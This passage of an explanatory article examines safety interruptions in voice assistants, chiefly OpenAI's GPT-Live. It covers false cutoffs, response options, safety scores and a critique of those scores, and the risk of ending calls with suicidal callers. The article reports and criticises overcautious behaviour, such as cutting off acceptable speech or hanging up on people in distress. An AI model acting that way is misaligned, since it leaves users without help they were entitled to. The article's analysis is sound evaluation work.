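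A developer can avoid some of this confusion by recording which check caused the cutoff and choosing the message to match. If the voice has changed, "Sorry, something went wrong with my voice" is more accurate than a remark about guidelines, and it doesn't imply that the user raised a forbidden subject. Repeated cutoffs on unrelated topics within a few minutes are a sign that the system is at fault. The application could then automatically start a new session, which one of the users was doing by hand.

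### What GPT-Live does when a check fires

In 2024, OpenAI described blocking the output or ending the conversation. In GPT-Live's system card, OpenAI reserves ending the call for higher-risk cases. The milder responses are steering or interrupting the reply, playing a spoken safety message and showing support resources as text. OpenAI can combine some of these, for example by interrupting the reply, then playing a spoken message and showing a helpline number on the screen.

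For biological and chemical risks, OpenAI says automated monitors may interrupt a potentially harmful conversation and end the call, and that it may give repeat offenders worse service or take action against them. OpenAI also says in the launch announcement that it adapted ChatGPT's self-harm support for voice, including the offer of a crisis helpline, and that it may notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's.

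Neither document specifies which signals lead to which response or gives any figures for how well the live checks work, such as how long the voice continues after a detection, how many calls the system interrupts, or how many of those interruptions are mistakes. OpenAI says it designed the system-level safeguards to be on par with those for its text models, but this is a design goal rather than a measured result. An outsider therefore can't tell whether GPT-Live makes fewer false cutoffs than Advanced Voice Mode did.

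Someone whose call ends for safety reasons may also have trouble finding out why. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* lists three reasons a conversation may end: a usage limit, the maximum session length, and a conversation too long for the model's context. It lists background noise, long pauses and other people's speech as possible causes of interruptions. The page doesn't mention safety checks, so a user who follows its advice after a false cutoff may buy better headphones, which won't fix the problem.

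According to the page, OpenAI keeps audio clips from GPT-Live and Advanced Voice Mode for 30 days, together with the transcript, which could help with complaints. OpenAI warns that the transcript may not match what either side said, so a reviewer who wants to know what the voice was saying when the system stopped it should listen to the clip within those 30 days, after which only the transcript may be left.

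### Comparing voice products

The table compares what each product checks and when, covering ChatGPT's two systems and two services already described, the shopping host Ottilie and the voice chat on Roblox.

| Product | What it checks | When | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Voice Mode (2024) | Transcripts of both speakers, the assistant's voice, music | Some checks before the reply, others during it | The system blocks the reply, and users report a message in another voice |
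| GPT-Live (2026) | Inputs and outputs | During the conversation | Steering, an interruption, a spoken message, text or the end of the call |
| Ottilie | All text on its way to the voice | Before the host speaks | Viewers don't hear text that the gate rejects |
| Roblox voice chat | The sound of players' speech | After a stretch of speech | A warning, then penalties if the player persists |

These differences suit the products. Ottilie's audience is used to waiting, and Roblox mainly aims to change how players behave later. ChatGPT has to answer a single listener quickly, so it is the most prone to late interruptions.

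Anyone evaluating Gemini Live, Alexa+, Claude's voice mode or another assistant can ask its maker the questions covered in the table and request two measurements: the time from the first disallowed word until the listener's speaker goes silent, and the share of ordinary calls in which the system interrupts acceptable speech. A maker that says only that its product "monitors conversations in real time" has not provided either measurement.

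### What the GPT-Live scores measure

OpenAI published results for how GPT-Live answers difficult requests, using two sets of tests. One consists of recordings that users agreed to share, processed to reduce the personal information in them. For the other, OpenAI generated prompts from its safety policies and turned them into speech, which let it include rare situations. Higher scores are better.

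| Subject | Real audio: Advanced Voice Mode | Real audio: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic audio: Advanced Voice Mode | Synthetic audio: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
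| Hate | Not tested | Not tested | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | Not tested | Not tested | 0.61 | 0.97 |

If the scores are shares of acceptable replies, as they appear to be, unacceptable replies fell from 26% to 3% for illicit behaviour on real audio, and from 28% to 2% on the synthetic self-harm prompts. These are large improvements, but the comparison favours GPT-Live. OpenAI built the real-audio set around cases that Advanced Voice Mode had not handled ideally, and aimed the synthetic set at areas where it expected its existing models to do worst. A new model with different weaknesses would tend to do better on such tests even if it were no safer overall.

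GPT-Live-1 did worse only on emotional reliance, and only on real audio. The drop from 0.88 to 0.82 goes against the tilt, which is a reason to take it seriously, but OpenAI reports that it isn't statistically significant. A difference of that size would usually become significant with about 270 recordings per model, so the category probably contained a few hundred at most, too few to tell whether the model is slightly worse or the sample was unlucky.

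The score for emotional reliance rose from 0.72 to 0.91 on the synthetic prompts. OpenAI explains that these prompts present clearer risks, while its real recordings often involve longer histories, more ambiguous situations and users who keep pushing the model towards an unsafe answer. The real recordings are probably the better guide to emotional reliance, because someone can come to depend on an assistant over many calls in which no single reply looks alarming.

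Free users got a smaller model, GPT-Live-1 mini. It scored 0.84 on mental health with real audio, compared with 0.90 for the larger model. On emotional reliance it scored 0.78, the same as its predecessor. A safeguard around the smaller model would therefore have more unsafe responses to catch in the conversations where a clumsy interruption could do the most damage.

All these tests score the reply and don't isolate the layer that interrupts it. A model that refuses from its first word scores high even though there is nothing to interrupt. A reply that fails gets the same score whether the deployed system would stop it after two words or let it run to the end. The 0.97 score is therefore not the share of harmful speech that a filter catches.

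The red teaming doesn't fill this gap either, because OpenAI had the testers work without system-level safeguards. They started with a version that had no safety training, then ran two more rounds as OpenAI improved it. This is a good way to learn what the model will say without those safeguards. For GPT-4o, OpenAI had also run a final phase in which 65 red teamers used Advanced Voice Mode in the iPhone app in real time. That kind of test is closer to what a listener hears and can reveal late or mistaken interruptions if the safeguards are on.

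ChatGPT has also changed models since July. Exame's *ChatGPT ganha voz de 'vovó' e promete entender melhor diferentes sotaques* (2026) reports that OpenAI began releasing GPT-Live-1.1 on October 15, with better understanding of accents and of speakers who switch languages. That could reduce false cutoffs if transcription errors cause some of them, though nobody has shown this. *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1*, from the Russian-language technology site kv.by, reports that the new models did worse than their predecessors on sensitive content, mental health, emotional reliance and cruelty. OpenAI intends to look into the causes. Emotional reliance has now apparently got worse twice, though the July drop might have been chance. The new model has its own system card, listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, so the July scores shouldn't be used to judge it.

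### Cutting off a caller in distress

A false cutoff is a nuisance during a physics lesson, but someone who has just told an assistant that they want to die may take it as a rejection, especially if the voice adds "Can I help you with something else?", as it did for 0x4d44.

The 2024 rules could have produced that result. In one part of the GPT-4o card, OpenAI describes blocking the reply if the user's speech contains erotic or violent language, and in another, if the speech contains a request for such content. A caller who describes a partner's violence uses violent language without requesting any, so the first rule could block the reply where the second would not. A check on the user's words has to distinguish disclosures from requests to avoid blocking replies to callers who need help.

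Elliot Taylor, a former youth worker, runs ThroughLine, a New Zealand company that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired to direct users to crisis support. In Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026), he warns that when an AI shuts down a conversation after someone discloses a crisis, "no one knows that happened" and the person may still have no support. He adds that people in distress tell chatbots things they would be too embarrassed to tell another person, and that governments could increase the danger by pressing platforms to cut off sensitive conversations. Taylor was speaking about chatbots in general, and his company sells the referrals that would replace a cutoff. But his argument applies especially to voice calls, which may leave the caller with nothing to read afterward.

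OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* describes how more than 170 mental health experts helped the company improve ChatGPT's default model in October 2025, so that it would better recognise distress, respond with care and guide people towards support in the real world. OpenAI reports that replies that didn't meet its standards fell by 65–80%. The work wasn't about voice, but it also suggests keeping the call open, because an assistant can hardly respond with care or guide anyone to support once the call has ended.

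Letting the assistant keep talking can also harm the caller. It might describe a method of suicide, agree that the caller's family would be better off without them, or encourage the caller to rely on it instead of on other people. On real recordings that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, GPT-Live-1 fell short in about 4% of self-harm cases and 10% of mental health cases.

Developers can more easily avoid both dangers if they treat stopping a sentence and ending the call as separate actions. Taylor's warning is about a conversation that shuts down, and it doesn't justify letting an assistant finish explaining how many tablets are fatal. The system can silence that sentence at once, keep the call open, and continue with a prepared line such as "I'm still here. I want to help you reach someone who can support you now."

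The system should also need much stronger evidence to end a call than to stop a sentence, because wrongly hanging up on someone who is suicidal does far more damage than wrongly cutting off one sentence and staying on the line.

OpenAI hasn't explained how GPT-Live handles this choice. The launch announcement mentions ending the conversation "in higher-risk cases" and, separately, support for conversations about self-harm. It doesn't make clear whether a caller in immediate danger counts as a higher-risk case. If so, the people in the greatest danger would be the most likely to have their calls ended. Developers writing their own rules should state that a high risk of suicide is a reason to continue the call.

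Staying on the line helps most if the assistant can pass the caller to a person. When a chatbot detects signs of a crisis, ThroughLine matches the user with a nearby human-run service from its network of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries, which it checks constantly. Reuters describes this for self-harm, domestic violence and eating disorders, but doesn't report how it works in a voice call. A voice product could offer to connect the call directly, so the caller wouldn't have to write down a number and dial it.

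A referral can also fail after the assistant has made it. ThroughLine is working on a similar service for people who show signs of violent extremism. Reuters first reported a settled plan to send ChatGPT users there, but the later text in Free Malaysia Today's *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) says only that they "could be directed in the future". Henry Fraser, an AI researcher at Queensland University of Technology, supports the idea but told Reuters that its success may depend on the follow-up and on the quality of the services people are referred to. Reuters also cites a 2025 study by New York University's Stern Center, which found that sympathisers of militant groups moved to less regulated services such as Telegram when platforms moderated more heavily. Callers in distress may behave differently, but some who are turned away by an assistant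 may also look for one with fewer safeguards.

There is evidence that ChatGPT sometimes fails to act at all. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'* describes how Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT for Teens with more than 4,000 prompts. On new accounts linked to parents, researchers talked about suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating for up to an hour without triggering any parental alerts. Older accounts with weeks of relevant conversations did eventually trigger alerts. ChatGPT also didn't direct the teenager to appropriate help in more than a quarter of the situations that experts had designed to require a referral.

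TechRadar doesn't mention voice, so these results can't be counted as failures of GPT-Live's interruptions. But they do cast doubt on the notice to linked parents, one of the measures OpenAI lists for voice. The difference between new and old accounts suggests that the alerts may depend on account history, which a first-time caller doesn't have. Developers should therefore run their crisis tests from both new and established accounts, and check each time whether the caller was offered help, whether the line stayed open, and whether any promised alert reached the intended person.
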